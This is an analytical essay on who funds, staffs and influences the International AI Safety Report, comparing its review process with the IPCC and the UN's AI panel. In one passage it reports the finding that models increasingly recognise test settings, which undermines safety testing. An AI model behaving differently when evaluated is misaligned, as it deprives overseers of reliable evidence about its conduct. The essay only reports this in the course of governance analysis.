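The rules don't cover funding. The best evidence on it is *International Resource* (2025), a notice dated 23 April 2025 on Find Tender, the British government's procurement website. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was looking for an outside organisation to "source, onboard, contract, employ and pay" the people needed for the next edition, including technical specialists to write it. This confirms Peter Kahl's reading that British money pays for drafting as well as administration.

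According to Find a Tender, the £720,000 contract with Mila was due to run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026, and both Key Updates and the 2026 edition came out in that period. Divided equally among the 33 members of the writing team, the money would be about £22,000 each. The actual payments were surely less even, since some of the money presumably covered recruitment and administration, and many of the writers had jobs elsewhere. In August 2024, the UK government published an award notice for a separate contract for the first report.

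Neither a budget for the whole project nor a list of other governments' contributions seems to be public. If the UK pays for nearly everything, it can end the series by not renewing a contract, but its funding wouldn't let it rewrite a chapter.

Hiring through Mila gives the writers some protection, because their contracts are with a research institute and not with the department whose policies their work may affect. The money also goes to an institute the Chair founded. This makes him more independent of the UK, but the department relied on his own institute to find the experts.

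### The Secretariat

The opening pages of each publication list the Secretariat's staff by employer.

| | UK institute | Mila | UK share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not named | 1 | Unknown |
| January 2025 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| November 2025 | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| February 2026 | 9 | 5 | 64% |

The UK's share fell because Mila added people. Mila has also had less turnover. Both of its staff listed in January 2025 were still listed in February 2026, compared with three of the eight from the UK institute, and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila is the only person on all four lists. However, the lists don't include job titles or hours, so they don't show who handled the Panel's comments, which would matter more than how many staff each institution supplied.

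The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the UK science department. It tests leading models before their release and informs policymakers about the risks, so it has a professional interest in the Report's contents. In the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise test settings. Institute staff were coordinating edits to a text that discusses how far to trust the kind of tests their colleagues run.

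The institute has treated the Report as partly its own work. A week after the interim edition came out, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, listed it as "Product 3" in an account of its output that also promoted Inspect, its software for testing AI systems. It wrote that "we published" the report, and it provided the Secretariat. The institute was probably trying to show how much it had done as a new organisation, but its staff would still have found it hard to see the Report as someone else's work.

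The rules allow the Secretariat to do more than administration. It should advise the Chair "in all their duties" and on suiting the text to policymakers. Advice on suiting the text could include suggesting that a technical passage be shortened, which is harmless, but it could also include warning that ministers will dislike a sentence, which might compromise the report's independence.

Governments were more cautious when they designed the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, and not to advise on the content of reports. If they thought it was risky for a UN office to advise scientists on wording, the same concern applies to an office that belongs mostly to one government.

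No published evidence shows that British staff softened, dropped or reworded a comment to suit the UK, but outsiders would find this almost impossible to detect because neither the comments nor the Secretariat's advice to Bengio is public. Mila's presence offers some protection, since its staff could have noticed unusual handling and told the Chair. A simpler protection, which may already be in place, is to send the writers every Panel comment unedited, alongside the Secretariat's summary.

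### Crown ownership and ministers' forewords

Under paragraph 21 of the rules, the UK Crown owned the copyright in the first two publications. The 2026 edition is also marked "Crown owned", although that paragraph did not apply beyond the first report. The first two editions look like departmental publications because they have serial numbers from the UK science department's research series, DSIT 2024/009 and DSIT 2025/001.

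The UK's copyright and the serial number are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. All three editions are under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the source, so the UK couldn't use its copyright to stop a critic from reprinting an awkward chapter. Serial numbers are used for filing, and departments often publish research they didn't write. Ownership matters more before publication, when the text is not yet licensed and the department controls the website.

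Ministers' forewords have a more visible effect. Each edition has one from the UK and one from the country hosting the next summit, or a joint foreword from both:

- May 2024: Michelle Donelan for the UK and Lee Jong-Ho for South Korea.
- January 2025: Peter Kyle for the UK and Clara Chappaz for France, writing together.
- February 2026: Kanishka Narayan for the UK and Ashwini Vaishnaw for India.

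The ministers don't follow the ban on policy recommendations. Lee's foreword is titled a "Call to Action". Kyle and Chappaz call for "bold and ambitious action" and insist that nobody will adopt AI without safety. Vaishnaw writes that "responsible openness of AI models" and fair access to computing power and data are essential. How openly developers should release their models is one of the most disputed questions in AI policy. The writers have to stay neutral in the 2026 edition's section on it, but people who read from the beginning see a minister's opinion first.

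The ministers sign their forewords, so a careful reader won't mistake them for the scientists' findings. The forewords may also have helped the Report politically, since a minister who has publicly introduced a document is less likely to dismiss it later. But governments got space at the front to argue for their own views, while the one published objection from a Panel member was printed at the back.

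### Nominated reviewers and appointed writers

Governments choose the Panel's members. In January 2025, about half of the members were serving officials. Little is public about what instructions, if any, the nominees received.

The Chair appoints the writers and Senior Advisers, so governments can't put an ally in charge of a chapter to make it more favourable to them. This is good evidence that the report is independent. The UK could have a small influence through the Secretariat, which may advise on the choice of writers.

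Some of the people Bengio appointed work for public bodies. Nicole Wheeler, a writer on the 2026 edition, is listed under the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, which the UK government funds. David Dalrymple, of the same agency, was a Senior Adviser for the two editions before that. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer, works at Inria, France's national institute for computing research. None of these jobs involves defending government policy, and excluding everyone with a public employer would remove much of the world's academic talent, but the writing team does have links to the state.

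### Influence on the wording

Bengio credits governments' nominees with changing the text. In the foreword that contains the promise of complete independence, he writes that the Panel members' perspectives and careful review "have broadened and strengthened this interim report". The writers could take good advice and still be independent.

They are much harder to reconcile with "no government influence". That claim was about the January 2025 edition. The best evidence for that edition is Ciarán Seoighe's account that the team in the UK dealt with Ireland's objections on human rights. If he is right, a government's nominee asked for something and got at least part of it.

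Seoighe was arguably passing on the views of Irish researchers, which would make this influence by scientists and not by a government. That argument is weaker for a nominee who is a ministry's lawyer or its head of foreign relations, and nobody has published a breakdown of which comments came from whom. The UK also calls all the nominees representatives. If they represent their governments, their comments that change the report are government influence in the ordinary sense.

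Influence of this kind may well have improved the Report, since an official who knows how a law works can correct a writer who has misunderstood it. The worry is that writers might accept a comment because of who made it. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without the unpublished comments and drafts.

### Power to block or delay

The rules include no step at which governments approve the text, and the Chair can publish without the Panel's consent. This is the strongest evidence that governments don't control the report. The arrangement has been tested at least once, when the United States declined to back the 2026 edition and it was published anyway.

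The UK also has unusual influence over when the Report comes out, because the Secretariat must make sure it is published on time and the government ran the website that hosted the first two editions. A department that disliked a finding could have delayed the release, regardless of Bengio's authority under the rules. There is no sign that this happened, and slow drafting would explain the first full report's short delay just as well.

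Blocking an edition would have backfired badly on the UK. Bengio and dozens of writers would have had the text, and a suppressed report on AI risk would have attracted more attention than a published one. The Report's move to its own website has reduced the UK's practical power a little further. Quieter pressure, such as asking for a paragraph to be held until the next edition, would have done the UK less harm and been much harder to detect.

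The rules make an exception for government confidentiality, but it doesn't clearly allow a government to remove a finding. The writers work from published research, so little in the text should be secret.

### The ban on policy recommendations

The ban helps protect the writers from governments, because they can cite it when a country wants praise for its new AI law or criticism of a rival's. Officials also have less reason to fight over a text that doesn't recommend policies to their ministers. Pouget and colleagues argue that an ideal assessment would be relevant to policy without prescribing any, which would preserve its scientific credibility and keep it out of global politics.

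Governments decided before the scientists began work that the report would make no policy recommendations. On his website, Bengio writes that the interim edition makes none, "as requested". The 2026 edition reports that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary. It can also report evidence on whether those efforts work. But even if the evidence showed that they work poorly, the report couldn't conclude that governments should replace them with law, which is convenient for any government that would rather not legislate.

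The limit on recommendations is also less strict than it seems. The 2024 rules exclude them altogether, but the 2025 and 2026 editions rule out only "specific" ones. The added word may be accidental, but it leaves room for general advice. IISD headlined its article on the 2026 edition with the phrase "Recommends Solutions", and wrote that the Report recommends combining several methods of managing risk. The Report's statement could be defended as a finding about what works, but ministry officials may still read it as advice.

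The ban on policy recommendations probably helps more than it hurts. Without it, thirty governments would judge each edition against their own opinions about regulation, and the Panel would be much more political. Others can still use the evidence, and Bengio can argue for policies under his own name. No government asked for the scientists' collective judgement about what to do, and the ban mainly hurts readers who want it.

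### The case for scientific independence and the case against

Published accusations that a government distorted a finding in the Report are hard to find. The more developed criticism is that too few governments had real influence over it. Pouget and colleagues note that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and that the scope was narrow. They warn that concentrating on the dangers of advanced AI could look like a choice of priorities, and could frustrate countries, including China and France, that worry more about missing the economic benefits. They think scientific rigour isn't enough to make governments accept an assessment, and that policymakers who have helped to draft one are more likely to act on it.

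The same paper makes the best case for the Report's independence. AI changes quickly and the evidence is often weak, so an assessment needs scientists who can work fast and in technical depth. Involving policymakers slows the work and can dilute the findings, especially when the writers must judge how likely a future scenario is. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a yearly assessment of advanced AI led mainly by independent scientists, alongside a broader UN process in which governments have a much larger role.

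The criticism and the defence are about different goals, and the defence seems stronger for a document meant mainly to get the science right. Governments may find it easier to accept a finding that thirty of them have negotiated, but the finding is less useful if the negotiation changed it. The criticism is stronger when applied to the UK's special position, because scientists can be independent without one country choosing the Chair, paying the writers and supplying most of the staff.

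The UK is hosting the Secretariat only until a long-term host takes over, and Pouget and colleagues discuss three candidates. The international network of AI safety institutes would be the natural successor, but its own future was uncertain when they wrote. The OECD has done similar work for years, but its membership is fairly exclusive. The International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, is less entangled in geopolitics but has weaker funding.

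The network would spread the work among several governments' institutes, which would reduce British influence but leave the Secretariat under government control. The OECD answers to its member states. The Science Council would handle comments most independently of governments, but it would need funding, most likely from the same governments.

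## How government review works in the climate panel and the UN's AI panel

Governments can comment on drafts of the Report but have no vote on the text. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UK cited as an inspiration for the Report's rules, governments can comment on drafts and vote on the text. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. Governments help to choose its members, but its founding rules don't give them a draft to comment on or a vote on the text.

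The word "panel" refers to a different group in each case. The Report's Panel consists of the nominees who advise Bengio, the IPCC's panel is its member governments, and the UN's panel is the 40 experts who write its report.

### From outline to final draft at the IPCC

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but its 195 member governments get involved before the writing starts. Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, a scoping meeting drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, and an elected committee called a bureau chooses from these nominees or adds other experts.

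Governments can try to keep subjects out when they agree on the outline. According to *Governmental Approval*, a book chapter on the IPCC, some oil-producing countries have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. For the Report, Bengio makes the final decision on scope.

Outside experts review the first draft of a climate panel report, normally for eight weeks. Governments receive this draft only for information. They comment formally on the second draft, alongside the experts, in a round that lasts at least eight weeks. Each government has to send one integrated set of comments, so its ministries must agree on what to ask for. The International AI Safety Report does not require governments to combine their comments in this way.

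Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who can't be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, they help find reviewers, make sure that authors give every substantive comment appropriate consideration, advise authors on contentious points, and check that the text reflects genuine controversies. Review editors can't dictate the wording, but they can notice when an author dismisses a good objection. The Report's published procedure doesn't include this role.

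The IPCC keeps drafts confidential until a report is finished, then publishes them with the comments from experts and governments and the authors' replies. Reviewers can therefore work in private, but they know that outsiders will eventually see what they asked for. This probably discourages some weaker requests, and it lets researchers study how authors handled the requests they received.

### Approving the summary line by line

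Governments "accept" the full report, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through it line by line. To "approve" the summary for policymakers, they send written comments on the final draft, and their delegates then meet to discuss and agree on every line.

The meetings are slow. For a synthesis report, which combines the findings of several other reports, the rules give delegates five to seven working days to approve a summary of 5 to 10 pages line by line and go through a longer text of 30 to 50 pages section by section.

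The main limit on governments is that the summary must be consistent with the full report, and the rules call for consulting the leading authors to check this, so a delegate can't simply replace a finding with a more convenient one. But the rules also let authors change the chapters after acceptance to keep them consistent with the summary, as long as they list the changes in writing. A sentence that governments negotiated can therefore lead to a change in the scientific text.

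A working group open to all governments approves the summary. The full IPCC can't change it afterwards, but it can note substantial disagreements when it accepts the report, so a government that loses an argument can still have its objection recorded.

In Berlin in April 2014, governments approving the summary of a report on how to reduce emissions deleted material that grouped countries' emissions by national income, though the data stayed in the full report. This was sensitive because governments were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the groupings could influence arguments about which countries should do more.

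In the journal *Science*, some of the report's authors disagreed about the episode. In *Getting serious about categorizing countries*, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi (2014) wanted better ways of grouping countries. In *Political implications of data presentation*, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha (2014) argued that the choice of groups is itself political. On their view, a government could object to a figure without disputing its numbers.

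The deletions made the summary less informative but not false. Omissions still matter because many more people read a summary than the chapters behind it. Pouget and colleagues also report, without testing it, an accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts to reach political compromises.

IPCC summaries usually get longer during government approval. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared successive versions of several summaries and found that the text grew by 17% to 53%. They also describe approval as a way for scientists and governments to build joint ownership of the findings. Several of these researchers had worked on IPCC reports, and counting changes to a text doesn't show whether governments later acted on it.

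*Politics of Approval*, another book chapter on the IPCC, traces how sentences and figures from an approved summary reach ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations. This is some indirect evidence that governments take the summary seriously. Approval is politically useful because countries may later quote the summary to one another, which also gives delegates good reason to argue over its wording.

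### What IPCC officials want to change

The IPCC is supposed to review its principles at least every five years. The review due in 2020 stalled during the pandemic, and the subject came before governments again at a meeting in Bangkok in March 2026. The secretariat's paper for that meeting (IPCC, 2026) collects bureau members' views and lists 12 topics as priorities.

The most basic gap in the rules is the lack of a fallback if governments fail to agree on a summary. Şiir Kılkış, a bureau member, called this a void and asked for contingency planning. Without a fallback, one delegation that refuses to give way can put the whole text at risk, which gives the others a strong reason to offer it a concession. Under the Report's 2024 rules, Bengio would decide and the objector could ask for a note.

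Majority voting would be one solution, but it would face strong opposition. In a discussion of who should set report timetables, Saudi Arabia and another participant, Malak Nory, called consensus a "red line" and considered the subject outside the bureau's mandate. In the same discussion, France complained that governments had postponed decisions on the current assessment's timetable from one meeting to the next, which it said had never happened before.

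Attendance is another problem, because a government entitled to approve every line has much less say if its only delegate leaves before the meeting ends. Nory wrote that a small number of members, mostly from developed countries, could approve key parts of a report without broad consensus. She proposed that at least half the members be present for every approval. Others asked for funding for an extra delegate from each developing country, a reserve day in case meetings overrun, and attention to the size of the largest delegations.

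The paper also raises doubts about the review editors. Their numbers vary between chapters, and some may come from the same country or institution as the authors whose work they check. Kılkış suggested that the editors organise group reviews to handle the growing number of comments. The IPCC's safeguards are more extensive than the Report's, but they need a lot of people and time.

### How the UN's AI panel chooses its members

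The UN General Assembly created the UN's AI panel in August 2025 by adopting the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. Under the resolution, the panel covers only non-military AI and is to produce one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

Selection for the UN's AI panel starts with an open call and published criteria. Governments can nominate people, and the UN Secretary-General must give their nominations "due consideration". The Secretary-General then recommends 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. According to the Inquirer, Secretary-General António Guterres said he had chosen the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies.

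Governments choose the UN panel's members collectively through the General Assembly, so no country can insist on sending its own official. On the Report's Panel, each government fills its own seat. The UN panel's members write its text, while the Report's nominees only advise the writers. Governments therefore have more formal power over who writes the UN panel's text than over who writes the Report, but less formal power over the draft itself.

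Candidates for the UN's AI panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The IPCC's bureau was still divided in 2026 over whether to require disclosure at nomination. Some members thought it would prevent disruption later, while others feared it would put off candidates from developing countries.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, so his fellow members chose Bengio for his UN position rather than one government. Bengio has the final decision on wording at the Report, but the resolution doesn't give the co-chairs that power.

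### How the UN panel reviewed its first report

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out four months after the panel's first meeting. The members describe three months of intensive work, with a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They claim "full discretion" over the content, a phrase the International AI Safety Report also uses.

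Most of the review of the preliminary report seems to have taken place among the UN panel's 40 members. The resolution lets them consult outside experts informally, but the report doesn't describe a round of outside review and leaves wider consultation to later briefs and annual reports. The members come from different fields and can catch many of each other's mistakes, but they can't replace reviewers who had no part in writing the text.

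The resolution that set up the UN's AI panel does not include a step for governments to review or approve a draft. The co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, and the panel presents its report at an annual UN meeting on AI governance. Governments could use the briefings to ask for different topics or a different emphasis, but they would be commenting on the panel's work in general rather than on a draft.

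The panel's members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The panel has also limited its staff's influence on the text. Three editors who work for the United Nations University report to the panel on substance and to the university only on administration. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the Report's Panel in 2025, coordinates the secretariat. Donors include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain.

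The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This helped the 40 members finish quickly, but readers can't tell how many of them had doubts about a particular paragraph.

The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel may review that report more thoroughly, so the preliminary report is weak evidence of how its review will work in the long run.

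### The three procedures compared

The table uses the Report's 2024 rules where nothing newer is public.

| | The Report | IPCC | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments and international organisations choose Panel members; the Chair appoints writers and Senior Advisers | Governments, observer organisations and bureaux propose authors; a bureau selects them | Candidates come through an open call; the Secretary-General proposes 40 and the General Assembly appoints them |
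| Who comments on drafts | Panel, Senior Advisers, specialists, companies and civil society | Experts first, then governments and experts together | Members of the panel; they may consult outside experts informally |
| Who approves | The Chair | Governments, line by line for the summary; they accept the full report as a whole | The panel's members, by broad consensus for the first report |
| Are comments public? | No | Yes, with authors' replies, after the report is finished | The founding resolution doesn't require it |
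| How dissent appears | A Panel member's differing view in a footnote or appendix | Competing scientific views in the text; governments' substantial disagreements noted at acceptance | A general statement that members need not endorse every point |
| Time | About six months for the interim edition, then roughly a year per edition | Five to seven years for a full assessment; over two years for a special report | Three months of work for the preliminary report, then yearly |

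The Report's method of recording dissent resembles the one the IPCC uses for its technical papers, which are short documents. Governments comment on a late draft of a technical paper but don't approve it, and the authors finish the text in consultation with the bureau. If the paper doesn't adequately reflect a differing view from the last government review, a footnote can record it. The UK's rules use much the same wording, so the UK may have borrowed this procedure. If it did, the Report would resemble one of the IPCC's minor products more than its well-known assessments.

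Government review accounts for less of the IPCC's slowness than the table might suggest. The IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* set out the timetable for a special report on cities, from the authors' first meeting in March 2025 to approval in March 2027. Governments have two eight-week review periods, one shared with experts, and a week for approval, which together take up 17 of about 105 weeks. Authors also need time to respond to governments' comments, but they spend most of the two years on drafting, meetings and expert review.

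The same 17 weeks would take up a third of the Report's yearly cycle. Bengio could probably fit in a shorter approval meeting, but the writers would have to stop work earlier, so the text would be more out of date when it came out.

### Political acceptance against speed and independence

Carnegie's 2024 paper and Oxford's 2025 proposal both start from the view that good science doesn't guarantee political acceptance. Pouget and colleagues argue that negotiating a text has value in itself, because the officials who do it also work on AI policy at home and in other international bodies. But negotiation also slows the work and can dilute the findings, so they wanted governments deeply involved only in the UN's report, not in the yearly one on advanced AI.

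They expected the UN to do badly if it left everything to scientists. They warned that such a process could weaken coverage of AI risks and would still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The General Assembly largely ignored this advice when it set up an independent panel whose reports don't need government approval.

The UN's first report only partly supports their warning about coverage. It covers agriculture, education, culture and children's rights as well as dangerous capabilities, and it is less than a third as long as the Report's 2026 edition, so it can't discuss advanced AI in the same depth. But its summary states that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, so the broader scope hasn't led it to leave out the most contested risk.

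Pouget and colleagues also considered the UN committee that assesses the effects of radiation. Governments supply it with data and review its drafts but don't approve them, which is close to how the Report works. The General Assembly then acknowledges the committee's reports in resolutions, which adds to their legitimacy. Pouget and colleagues doubted that the model would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. Still, the committee's example suggests that governments can endorse a body's work without negotiating the wording.

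The Oxford proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), was meant to get more of both benefits from a single report. It was written before the General Assembly had settled the UN panel's design. It proposed that a committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to government or industry would write the annual report, and an advisory council of 40 member states would approve it.

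Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote without the two-thirds majority needed to change the experts' wording. Morse and colleagues compare these footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a state join an agreement while rejecting part of it. A government that disliked one paragraph could add a footnote instead of blocking the whole report, and the experts would have less reason to weaken the paragraph.

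The footnotes would clearly come from governments, unlike Ciarán Seoighe's objections in the Report's interim edition. The plan would also let advisory councils for industry and civil society add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed, so a single company couldn't add one on its own.

The weakness of the footnotes is that a state could add one without evidence. Readers might see a dozen objections under a sentence about open models and conclude that the science was in doubt, even if the governments only disliked what the sentence implied for their industries. Requiring a reason and a source for each footnote would reduce this problem, but someone would have to judge whether the source was good enough.

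The two-thirds rule is a bigger threat to independence because it protects the experts from a few hostile governments but not from a large coalition. Evidence that this kind of government influence makes countries more likely to use a report comes mostly from other fields. The General Assembly did not adopt the proposed council.

### What the American refusal can show

The United States declined to back the Report's 2026 edition after commenting on earlier drafts. Supporters of government approval could argue that the country had little to lose by refusing, since it had never voted on the text or negotiated it. Defenders of independence could reply that the edition came out anyway. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, an American objection might have delayed the summary or forced changes to it.

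The reply is stronger, because it follows from how the rules work. The argument for approval depends on a guess that a vote would have kept the support of the United States, which the country's conduct elsewhere makes doubtful. In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the IPCC, where the United States had a say on every line of the summaries. An American representative also criticised the selection of the UN's AI panel, which has two American members, as "nontransparent", and the Inquirer quotes her as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies".

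Within a few months, the United States had rejected or criticised three bodies that give governments very different amounts of power, so it probably objected to international bodies of this kind more than to the Report's review procedure.

One refusal can't show whether government approval makes other countries more likely to accept a report. The United States gave no public reason, and 29 countries stayed on the Panel without having a vote. Staying on the Panel is also weak evidence of acceptance, since a government can do so and never use the findings. A better test would be whether governments cite the Report when they write laws or fund research, and whether governments whose nominees got changes made to it cite it more often. That comparison would still be hard to interpret, because a government that already cares about AI risk is more likely to send an active nominee.
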